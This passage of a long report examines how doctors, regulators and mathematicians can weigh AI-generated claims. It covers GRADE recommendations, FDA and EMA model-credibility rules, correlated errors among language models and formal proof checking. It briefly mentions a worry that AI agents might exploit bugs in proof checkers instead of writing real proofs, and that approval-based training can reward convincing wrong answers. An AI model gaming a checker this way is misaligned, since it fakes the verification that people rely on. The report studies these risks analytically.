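|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical societies | 2,303 | Anything below strong, or unrated | 73% | Not checked |
| Irish national guidelines | 151 | Low, very low or no studies | 64% | 55 of the 78 with some studies |
| GRADE's developers | 184 | Low or very low | 57% | 91 of 104 |
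| WHO, 2007 to 2012 | 289 | Low or very low | 55% | 25 of 160 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 926 | Low or very low | 54% | 19 of 504 |
| US heart disease | 715 | Low | 32% | 26 of 232 |
| US cancer | 531 | Low or insufficient | 23% | 40 of 122 |

Strong recommendations on weak evidence, called discordant recommendations, were about as common among GRADE's developers (57%) as in the Chinese medicine guidelines (54%). But 88% of the developers' discordant recommendations fitted an exception, compared with 4% of those in the Chinese medicine guidelines. The share of discordant recommendations is therefore a poor measure of how well a panel is doing unless someone also checks the reasons for them. The developers had an advantage in this comparison because they wrote the exceptions. Some of these percentages are calculated from the published counts.

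The direction of the advice also differed. All 504 discordant recommendations in the Chinese medicine guidelines favoured a treatment, compared with 81 of the developers' 104. In the US guidelines on heart disease and cancer, 302 of 354 (85%) favoured an intervention. Four of the five exceptions are mainly about avoiding harm or cost, yet most discordant recommendations in all three sets favoured doing something.

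In the Irish guidelines, most of the discordant recommendations that fitted an exception concerned life-threatening situations. Half of the eight guidelines were about emergencies, such as sepsis and severe bleeding during surgery, where trials are hard to run. Many of the discordant recommendations that fitted no exception dealt with local procedure, such as which organisation should be responsible for a task, and evidence about treatment effects matters little for that kind of advice.

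### Why panels give strong advice anyway

Alexander found that fewer than half of WHO's 160 discordant recommendations were clearly too strong. Of the rest, 25 fitted an exception and 33 rested on better evidence than the panel had said. One of the 33 advised offering HIV tests to couples together, which a randomised trial supported. Another 29 were statements of good practice, such as promptly separating people with symptoms of tuberculosis from other patients. Nobody has compared doing this with not doing it, but there is good evidence that symptoms help to identify infectious patients and that isolation reduces spread.

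That left 73 recommendations, or 46%, that should have been conditional under GRADE's guidance. One was to massage the uterus when a woman bleeds heavily after giving birth. The evidence was of very low certainty, and Alexander's reviewers worried that massage might delay more effective treatment. When Alexander interviewed panel members, one defended the advice by saying that massage costs nothing and causes little discomfort. The regret test depends on whether the action is harmless, and the reviewers and the panel member disagreed about that.

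Alexander interviewed 13 people who had worked on WHO guidelines with discordant recommendations. Several thought that nobody would act on conditional recommendations. One said that a conditional recommendation "isn't worth the paper it is written on". Another said that ministries with tight budgets would fund a few strong recommendations and throw out the conditional ones. Patients in poor countries could then miss out on a treatment they would otherwise have received.

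Others were reluctant to cast doubt on established practice. Doctors who had treated a disease the same way for twenty years would ask why the recommendation was now conditional. Some felt that panels had an ethical duty to recommend a probably helpful treatment, especially if better trials were unlikely. Some panel members were also much more confident than their own ratings implied. One panel rated the evidence for preventive tuberculosis treatment in children with HIV as low because the trials were in adults, although its members believed the treatment worked. Rating indirectness correctly would have removed the conflict between the panel's rating and its members' belief.

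Five methodologists who had advised WHO panels thought that conflicts of interest, financial and otherwise, also led panels to make discordant recommendations.

Health authorities may ignore conditional advice less often than feared. Alexander cites a first study which found that they adopted strong recommendations more often but also adopted many conditional ones. If that result holds, panels could be more candid about weak evidence without losing their influence.

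### Whether the exceptions are a loophole

The exceptions are broad enough that a panel could decide what to recommend and then look for one that fits. "Life-threatening", for example, could cover almost anything in an emergency guideline. None of the Irish guidelines mentioned an exception. Chong and colleagues matched the recommendations to exceptions afterwards, so their figures show that a justification was available but not that the panel relied on it.

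Yao and colleagues found a more definite loophole in the label "consensus based", which the US heart and cancer organisations use mainly for advice that rests on expert agreement because the evidence is poor. Where evidence was of low quality, the odds of a strong recommendation were 1.9 times as high under this label as under "evidence based", and the odds of a strong recommendation that fitted no exception were 2.5 times as high. Yao and colleagues object to the label because every panel has to interpret evidence and reach agreement. In their view, the label seems to excuse panels from matching the strength of their advice to the evidence.

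Alexander warns that an overly strong recommendation may entrench a harmful practice, discourage the research that would reveal the harm, and leave local health officials feeling unable to set their own priorities.

But the reviewers who judge these recommendations can also be wrong. Alexander's supervisor was Guyatt, and several of Alexander's colleagues had helped to develop GRADE. Alexander still acknowledges that the panels may be right and the guidance wrong, since researchers disagree about how much confidence observational studies deserve. Qureshi and colleagues add that trials can be unethical or impractical in surgery, emergencies and rare diseases. If panels could give only conditional advice in those areas, doctors would have little firm guidance where they may need it most.

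The best remedy is probably to keep the exceptions but require panels to say which one they are using. For uterine massage, the panel would have had to state that massage might save lives, that it believed the harms were small, and what it would regret if massage delayed other treatment. Readers could then dispute any of those judgements. A determined panel could still misuse an exception, but a weak justification would be easier to spot.

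### Acting on a model's warning

The same exceptions can help people decide what to do about an AI-derived claim that they can't check in time. Suppose the research assistant cites one case report to warn that the relapse drug and a common antibiotic can together cause a fatal heart rhythm. The patient needs an antibiotic today, and another one works equally well. The doctor should use the other antibiotic, for the same reason that the panel avoided rivaroxaban in pregnancy. If the warning is false, the patient loses almost nothing by taking the alternative.

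A warning about a software flaw can justify firm action before it is confirmed. Suppose a model reports that attackers could use a flaw in a hospital's scheduling program to read patients' records. The hospital could disconnect the program from the internet for an afternoon while engineers try to reproduce the attack. If they succeed, the hospital no longer has to rely on the model's report. But if the program controlled ventilators, disconnecting it might endanger patients, so the engineers would need to know more first.

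How certain a panel needs to be about an outbreak warning depends on the action it is considering. Suppose a model flags an unusual cluster of pneumonia cases as a possible sign that a new virus is spreading. Even a small chance of this would justify testing the patients and giving masks to the staff who treat them. It would not justify closing every school in the city, because the harm to children and parents would be certain and the benefit very uncertain. If tests then found a new virus, the case for closing schools would be stronger.

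A protective action may have a catastrophic risk of its own. A model may flag a risk that a patient's anticoagulant will cause a fatal bleed, but stopping the drug could cause a fatal clot. The exception for catastrophic harm doesn't show which option to choose when both could be fatal, so the doctor has to compare the two risks.

The warning also needs some support. WHO had trials in seasonal flu when it recommended oseltamivir, and the Endocrine Society had some evidence that testosterone spreads cancer. A language model can produce a plausible danger for nearly any drug on request. An assistant that warned about every pair of drugs would not help doctors identify the dangerous ones. It would also take up their time, and they might start to ignore it. A warning deserves action only if it gives reason to think the danger is more likely than it seemed before, which depends on the evidence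 behind it or on the assistant's record with similar warnings.

### Relying on a model's assurance

Assurances of safety need much more certainty than warnings do. Suppose we rate the harm of using the other antibiotic, which is slightly less convenient, as 1 and the harm of a fatal heart rhythm as 100.

| What the assistant says | Chance that it is right | Expected cost of giving the usual antibiotic | Expected cost of using the other one |
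|---|---|---|---|
| "The combination is dangerous" | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| "The combination is safe" | 90% | 10 | 1 |

A warning that is 10% likely to be true and an assurance that is 90% likely to be true both imply a 10% chance that the combination is dangerous. The doctor should therefore make the same choice in both cases, acting on the warning and not relying on the assurance. Given these stakes, a warning deserves action if it has more than about a 1% chance of being true, while an assurance needs to be about 99% certain before the doctor relies on it.

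A model also gives a kind of assurance when it checks for problems and flags none. Suppose a company uses a model to check 1,000 programs, 100 of which have a serious flaw. The model flags 80 of the flawed programs and mistakenly flags 90 of the 900 sound ones.

| Result | Programs | Programs with a serious flaw | Share with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 170 | 80 | 47% |
| Not flagged | 830 | 20 | 2.4% |

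The check is useful because it reduces the risk that an unflagged program is flawed from 10% to 2.4%. But if releasing a flawed program is 100 times as bad as delaying a sound one, the company should release a program only when that risk is below about 1%. To reach that level with the same number of false alarms, the model would have to find at least 92 of the 100 flaws. Until it does, engineers should investigate the flagged programs and check the rest further.

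Warnings are also often easier to confirm than assurances. One working attack proves that a program has a flaw, while a program that has survived many attacks may still fail against a better one. Similarly, a few well-documented deaths can reveal a drug's danger after thousands of uneventful prescriptions. For some programs, a company can prove particular safety properties mathematically. Such a proof can justify relying on an assurance about those properties, but a model's unsupported statement that it found nothing wrong can't.

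An uncertain claim is sometimes enough to act on when a mistake would show up early and could be undone. Trying antibiotics first for the stomach lymphoma depends on an uncertain claim that they work as well as radiotherapy, but doctors can usually still offer radiotherapy if the lymphoma does not respond. A doctor might also accept an AI assistant's claim that a milder skin cream works as well as a stronger one, and switch back if the rash returns. This reasoning would not extend to a claim that a patient can safely stop taking an anticoagulant, because the first sign of a mistake could be a stroke.

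## Rules that match scrutiny of a model to the consequences of its use

A claim that a patient can safely stop an anticoagulant needs far more support than a claim about a skin cream. A GRADE panel would rate the evidence for each claim and then decide what recommendation that rating supports. Engineers and drug regulators tend to start instead with what a model is for and how much harm a mistake could do, and then decide how much evidence the model needs.

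### A standard for simulated devices

The approach comes from engineering. Companies that make medical devices often simulate them on a computer as well as testing them in laboratories, animals and patients. For example, the maker of a heart pump can simulate blood flow through the pump to predict whether it will damage blood cells or cause clots. For years, each company checked these simulations in its own way, and there was no agreement on how much checking a regulator should expect.

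The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) worked with the FDA and medical device companies to develop V&V 40, a standard for deciding how much scrutiny a model needs. V&V stands for verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares the results with real measurements. According to ASME's *Modeling and Simulation*, a model's credibility should be in proportion to how far people rely on it as evidence and how bad a wrong decision would be.

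According to a presentation hosted by IMAG, a group of US agencies that fund biomedical modelling, a company that can't carry out its planned checks may also have to change what it uses the model for. If the pump maker had hoped to replace a laboratory test with the simulation, it could instead use the simulation to choose which of ten designs to build and test. That would need much less evidence because the laboratory test would still catch a bad design.

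### The FDA's seven steps

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) adapts these ideas to AI in drug development. The agency issued it in January 2025 as a draft with nonbinding recommendations. Drug Discovery News, a trade publication, reported in 2026 that the document was still a draft more than a year after the comment period closed, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final version since.

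The draft covers AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery, and office work such as drafting an application, provided this work doesn't affect patient safety or the reliability of a study. A company that used AI to discover the relapse drug would therefore not have to show under this framework that the discovery model was credible, but it would have to show that for a model it used to decide which trial participants needed close monitoring.

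The company, which the FDA calls the sponsor, first writes down the question the model will help answer. In one of the FDA's invented examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. Some participants turned out to be at low risk, and the sponsor wants to know which participants can go home after a dose.

In the second step, the sponsor defines the context of use, meaning exactly what the model will do and what other evidence will help answer the question. For Drug A, the model predicts each participant's risk from laboratory results and other information collected before the dose, and that prediction alone determines who goes home.

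The third step is to rate model risk, the possibility that the model's output will lead to a wrong decision and cause harm. It has two parts. Model influence is how much the model contributes compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be, based on the severity and probability of the harm. The sponsor rates the two independently, so adding other evidence can lower the influence but not the consequence. The FDA's second example is a system that inspects vials of an injectable drug.

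| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who can go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| What the model does | Predicts the risk of a reaction | Checks images of every vial |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The FDA took these three steps from V&V 40. ASME wrote that standard for physics-based models, where engineers know the equations and can check the software against them. AI models usually have no such equations, so the FDA's fourth step, a plan for establishing credibility, relies heavily on data and testing.

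In the plan, the sponsor describes the model, the data used to build it and the planned tests. The test data should be independent of the development data (for example, from a different trial), and the sponsor should report results with confidence intervals. If a person will work with the model, the sponsor should test the two together. The FDA may ask for very little of this when model risk is low, and for all of it and more when model risk is high.

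Under one item, a sponsor that starts with a pre-trained model should specify the data used to pre-train it. This would be difficult for anyone using a commercial language model, because most developers don't fully publish that data.

The sponsor then carries out the plan, reports the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for that use. If the sponsor or the FDA finds the model inadequate, the sponsor can add other evidence, test more rigorously, add development data, introduce safeguards or try another kind of model. It can also narrow or abandon the use. For models that stay in use, such as the vial inspector, the sponsor should keep monitoring performance and repeat some tests after a significant change.

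The draft gives no figure for how accurate a high-risk model must be. Sponsors are supposed to discuss that with the FDA early, which makes sense because the uses vary so much. But a sponsor has an incentive to describe its model's influence as low.

### One prediction, alone and with a second check

The FDA's examples involve two different models, so they don't show how the requirements change when a sponsor uses one model in two ways. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 people who take Drug A have the reaction, and the sponsor and the FDA agree that no more than 1 of those 50 should be at home when it happens. If the model's prediction alone determines who goes home, the model must miss no more than 2% of reactions.

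Now suppose that everyone the model classifies as low risk has a blood test before leaving, and that this test catches 80% of the reactions the model misses. The model can now miss 5 of the 50, because the blood test will catch 4 of them. The acceptable miss rate has risen from 2% to 10%, although the model's output and the danger of a reaction at home haven't changed.

Accepting a higher miss rate also reduces the amount of testing needed. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases gives an approximate upper limit on the miss rate. To show a rate below 2%, testers would need about 150 people who had the reaction, all correctly identified by the model. To show a rate below 10%, they would need about 30.

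The saving depends on the blood test catching the model's mistakes. If the test and the model rely on the same warning signs, the test might catch only 20% of the reactions the model misses. The model could then miss no more than 2.5% of all reactions, and testers would need about 120 cases, not many fewer than with no second check. A sponsor that only listed the blood test as additional evidence might rate model influence as low in both situations.

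Human review raises the same problem. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people used 36% of the AI system's incorrect verdicts even though they could read the evidence. A doctor who approves the model's list of low-risk participants may therefore catch only some of its mistakes. A sponsor could measure the model's influence by giving doctors the same cases with and without its predictions and counting how many decisions change.

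### European regulators

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also ties scrutiny to risk in its 2024 reflection paper on AI across the life of a medicine. It distinguishes "high patient risk", where an AI system affects patients' safety, from "high regulatory impact", where it substantially affects a regulator's decision. An AI system that measures the main outcome of a large trial might pose little direct danger to the participants, but an error could lead the agency to approve an ineffective drug.

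On 14 January 2026, the EMA and the FDA jointly published ten principles. TMF's *EMA and FDA set common principles for AI in medicine development* (2026) reproduces the EMA's announcement, which describes them as broad guidance for everything from early research to safety monitoring. Stephenson Harwood's *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice* lists a risk-based approach and a clear context of use among the principles, so the two agencies now share the main ideas of the FDA's draft. The principles are not formal guidance, though McGuireWoods, in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, expects them to lead to some. They are too general for a sponsor to use in determining how much evidence the Drug A model needs.

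The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, but Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) notes that most uses of AI in developing and monitoring medicines fall outside them. Guidance from the medicines regulators therefore matters more.

In July 2025, the European Commission consulted on a stricter annex to its manufacturing rules. Under the draft, companies should not use language models for critical tasks, such as those that directly affect patient safety or product quality. A ban like this is easy to enforce, but no amount of testing would allow a company to use a language model for these tasks.

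### Rules for people who review evidence

A research assistant that summarises trials does work closer to a systematic reviewer's than to a vial inspector's. In 2025, four organisations that set standards for evidence reviews (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) issued a joint statement on AI. Under the statement, reviewers may use AI if they can show that it won't undermine the rigour of the review. They remain responsible for the result, and they must report any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement. For example, a reviewer would have to report that a tool such as GRADErater had suggested a certainty rating, but not that a program had corrected the spelling.

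The four organisations also support a set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), which divides responsibilities between groups. Developers should publish how they built and tested a tool and what its limits are, so that reviewers can decide whether it suits their review and justify that choice. The Guidelines International Network, an association of organisations that write guidelines, published eight principles for guideline panels in 2025. These include planning the use of AI in advance, disclosing it, and checking that it adds something to existing methods.

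These rules have no equivalent of the FDA's two ratings. Reviewers would benefit from similar ratings, because the same error can matter much more in one review than in another. Suppose a model screens 5,000 abstracts for trials of the relapse drug and misses one relevant trial. The pooled result will probably change little if there are twenty relevant trials, but if there are only two, the reviewers have lost half their evidence.

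Reviewers also can't justify using a tool that its developers haven't tested properly. Under the rules, reviewers should look for sound tests, but often there may be none. In the 229 studies that Lai and colleagues examined, researchers rarely reported setting test articles aside before adjusting their instructions to the model.

### How the rules work in practice

Regulators have considerable experience with applications that use AI. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* counts more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, and RAPS's *DIA* reports that FDA officials saw a growing number of submissions in 2026 that combined AI with data from ordinary medical care. These reports show how often sponsors use AI, but not whether the framework leads to better decisions. The submissions from 2016 to 2023 also all predate the draft.

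The best-known test of the approach is AIM-NASH, a tool that scores images of liver biopsies in trials of drugs for a fatty liver disease. Pathologists often disagree about these images, so trials have commonly relied on a consensus of three. In March 2025, the EMA accepted the tool for use in trials, based on evidence that its readings, once verified by one pathologist, varied less than the usual consensus. According to IntuitionLabs, a software company, pathologists remain responsible for the final interpretation.

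AIM-NASH shows that a regulator can approve an AI tool for one narrow, well-defined use. It is less clear how much the pathologist reduces the tool's influence. The staff who measure Drug B's vials work independently of the model, but a pathologist who sees the tool's score before deciding may be inclined to agree with it.

According to a presentation published by NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, the older engineering standard V&V 40 has helped regulators accept simulations as evidence, but applying and documenting it is time-consuming. A large drug company can do this work, but a small hospital that wants to use an AI research assistant probably can't unless it can share the work with others.

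The FDA's plans for AI are uncertain. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer have both left, and that it is unclear who now leads its work on AI. The agency also uses its own language model, Elsa, to help staff write and summarise reports. The draft is addressed to industry, so it does not advise reviewers how far to trust Elsa's summary of a sponsor's trial.

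### Starting from certainty or from stakes

Starting from the stakes lets people determine how much testing a model needs before they rely on it. A panel using GRADE rates the existing evidence, but the rating doesn't specify how much more to collect. Under the FDA's approach, a sponsor can also avoid wasting effort on uses where mistakes hardly matter.

However, the FDA's framework covers a model in a particular use, while a doctor has to decide about a particular claim. The FDA's steps would help establish that the research assistant usually summarises studies well, but the doctor would still need something like GRADE to judge the studies behind this claim.

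General assistants also fit poorly with a fixed context of use, since a doctor can ask one about relapse and then about a rash. The FDA seems to recognise this difficulty, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency is considering their "unique risks". RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposal as a "competency-based approach". This would presumably test a range of abilities rather than one use at a time, somewhat as medical schools examine students. The comparison with medical exams is not encouraging, because in the study by Bean and colleagues, the models' exam scores were a poor guide to how well people did when using them.

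The two approaches can also give opposite advice when the stakes are high. For example, the assistant's warning about combining the relapse drug with an antibiotic is based on one case report, but GRADE's exception for catastrophic harm supports avoiding the antibiotic. Under the FDA's approach, model risk is high because the assistant is the only source and a mistake could be fatal, so the assistant needs extensive testing before anyone relies on it. A doctor who waited for that testing would be ignoring a warning that has almost no downside to follow.

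The conflict arises because decision consequence is a single rating for the whole question, although a mistake in one direction can be much worse than a mistake in the other. The FDA's discussion of Drug A covers only the harm of sending the wrong person home. The action threshold would also include the harm of keeping hundreds of people in hospital unnecessarily.

Sponsors can partly fix this by defining the use more narrowly. Suppose hospitals usually sent everyone home, and the sponsor used the Drug A model only to pick out people who should stay. A false alarm would keep someone in hospital for an unnecessary night, and a patient the model missed would be no worse off than without it, provided staff didn't become less watchful. The sponsor could then start using the model with far less evidence than it would need to send people home early.

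The two approaches also work together. The action threshold sets how certain the doctor must be overall, and the other evidence determines how much of that certainty must come from the model. This is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For the drug that can damage the liver, the threshold was 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1.

| Evidence apart from the model | Odds before asking the model | How much the model must multiply the odds | A model that would be good enough |
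|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the claim is as likely true as false | 1 to 1 | 19 times | Confirms 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones |
| Trials that make the claim 90% likely | 9 to 1 | About 2.1 times | Confirms 95% of true claims and 45% of false ones |

The last column comes from dividing the share of true claims the model confirms by the share of false claims it confirms. Testers can measure both shares, so they would know in advance what the model has to achieve. If it falls short, the doctor can look for more evidence or take a smaller step, such as discussing the drug with the patient without prescribing it yet.

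The calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to faults in the other evidence. If the model's confirmation of the claim is based on the same trials the doctor has read, it adds almost no evidence, and multiplying the odds by 2.1 would count those trials twice.

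## Where generated claims differ from medical evidence

A doctor can also count evidence twice by asking the same model the same question more than once. Suppose she asks the research assistant ten times whether the drug lowers relapse, and it answers yes every time. Those ten answers may be little better evidence than one, whereas ten trials that each found fewer relapses would be strong evidence.

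When reviewers pool trials, they assume that chance errors in one are independent of those in the others, because each trial has its own patients. These errors tend to cancel out, so the confidence interval narrows as reviewers add trials. A panel relies on this when it judges imprecision. Repeated answers from one model, however, come from the same training, and often from the same retrieved documents, so a mistake in one is likely to recur in the rest.

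### What ten answers are worth

A standard formula converts correlated answers into an equivalent number of independent ones. Let p be the probability that an answer is right, and r the correlation between any two answers. If r is 0, learning that one answer is right tells the doctor nothing about the next. If r is 1, the answers are all right or all wrong together. In the derivation given in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026), the share of right answers among n answers has a variance of

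p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n

Among m independent answers, the variance would be p(1 − p) ÷ m. The two are equal when

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

Ten answers with a correlation of 0.6 therefore count as 10 ÷ 6.4, or about 1.6.

| Correlation | 3 answers count as | 10 answers count as | 100 answers count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
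| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Asking more often soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r.

Measured correlations between repeated judgements by a single model are high. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven small and medium-sized models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times per item. On a set where half the answers were correct, the correlation between repeats ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. At the median correlation across all their tests, treating the ten as independent would make the standard error about 2.7 times too small, so a margin of error reported as 3 percentage points should have been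 about 8.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human readers counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

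Human readers often disagree about sentences like these, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But Kohli got a similar result, 2.0 effective votes, when the models picked the better of two answers. Other researchers have found the same pattern in quite different tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that when three leading models forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula, the three models counted as about 1.2 forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would count as 2.1.

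Better models may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A newer model may therefore make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to catch by asking another model. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact figures may have changed.

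A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote did not show which one.

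*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is the main evidence on the other side. It tested a method in which one strong model writes 12 candidate solutions to each problem and agreement with other models determines which is chosen. On seven benchmarks, this method beat choosing the strong model's most frequent answer by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. The paper attributes the gain to different models' errors being less correlated than one model's repeated errors. The type of question may explain part of the difference from the Colombian study. Wrong answers to an open problem can vary widely, but a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, and one of them is often tempting. A doctor's yes-or-no question about a drug is closer to a multiple-choice question.

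### What agreement between runs can show

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from published papers was true. HealthDay (2026) presented the result as a grade for how well ChatGPT judges scientific or medical claims, but every hypothesis came from a marketing or management journal, so the study is indirect evidence about medicine. The study's second round also used GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025.

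In that round, about 80% of answers matched the published findings. The model was right all ten times on 72.9% of hypotheses, wrong all ten times on 13.9%, and inconsistent on the remaining 13.2%. These percentages imply a correlation of at least 0.77 between repeated answers, so ten answers gave no more information than about 1.3 independent ones.

In the same counts, when all ten answers agreed, they were right 84% of the time, barely better than a single answer. When they disagreed, the individual answers were right only about half the time. Disagreement was therefore a good reason to distrust the model, but unanimity added little reassurance. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a mistake that recurs in 15 further attempts a "self-consistent error". Asking the same model again, however many times, will not expose such an error.

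A hospital should not choose a model for its consistency. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested models on medical concepts and found that, among models with similar medical knowledge, the more self-consistent ones were more prone to known mistakes. Within any one model, consistency on a concept did not predict which concepts the model got wrong.

Agreement between different models can be stronger evidence. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of them, compared with 72.0% overall. Their unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time if the judges had been independent.

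Under GRADE, a panel lowers its certainty rating when trials disagree without explanation, but does not raise it merely because they agree. A doctor can treat repeated answers the same way and count all the answers from one model as a single piece of evidence. Answers from several models should also count as one piece until someone has measured how correlated they are on similar questions. If she wants a second piece of evidence, the trials themselves are a better source than another chatbot.

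### Claims whose origin stops mattering

GRADE's starting levels depend on how researchers produced the evidence, because a panel can't look up the true effect of a drug. Some AI-generated claims don't need that kind of rating because they can be checked directly. If an assistant states that 89 × 97 = 8,633, a doctor can do the multiplication instead of relying on the assistant's record at arithmetic.

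Mathematicians can now check far more difficult claims in a similar way. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. Software usually does the checking, and Lean is the most popular program among mathematicians. Writing formal proofs used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In 2026, AI agents produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

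On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The proof had 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Two tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved was the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and several separately written programs had checked every step.

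That procedure did not depend on who or what wrote the proof. The same file would have received the same certificate even if it came from a model that had failed a thousand times before. Bias, imprecision and publication bias also do not apply, because a valid proof remains valid however many failed attempts its author discarded.

The checking programs can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked. The community responded with more checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Breitner also wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The checkers' developers worked separately and used different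 programming languages, so the checks are independent in a way that repeated answers are not.

### Whether the statement says what was meant

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement is the claim they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean using its standard type for natural numbers, which includes zero. The code would look right and compile, but the statement would be false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

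That mistake would be noticed, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as an interval that includes its endpoints, reaches a highest value. In the correct version, there is one point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y. If a model reverses the order, so that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as high, the statement is trivial because x can be y itself. A checker would accept the proof, and a reader who saw only the word "verified" might think the real theorem had been proved.

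A formal statement can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture of Lech's that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and the code is still good evidence for what it does prove. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers, none of which had Lean code.

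How much people have to check varies greatly. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone proved it. The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, was harder to check. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a formal proof of 43.1 million lines, produced in 24 days. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

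The post argues that the best evidence for the definitions is that the proof succeeded. This is strong evidence against some errors, such as a definition that wrongly left a real group off the list, because the theorem would then have been false and the proof impossible. It is weaker evidence against a definition that was too broad, which could have made the theorem easier to prove. Human experts still need to read the definitions, which is feasible at 5,600 lines but would not be at 43 million.

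Of GRADE's reasons for doubting evidence, only indirectness still applies to a formal proof. For example, engineers might prove that a hospital's dosing program never exceeds the maximum dose in its table, but a pharmacist would still have to check that the table is right and that staff enter weights in kilograms.

No proof can establish that the relapse drug works, because that depends on what happens to patients. But the doctor can still verify parts of the model's answer. She can look up whether a trial had 300 patients, and a statistician can recalculate the pooled result. After these checks, the model's reliability no longer matters for those parts, and GRADE's questions apply only to the trials.

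### Models trained on approval

Developers often train language models on people's reactions to their answers, whereas a drug has the same effect on patients whatever a guideline panel hopes to find. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind that people prefer. If people can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both.

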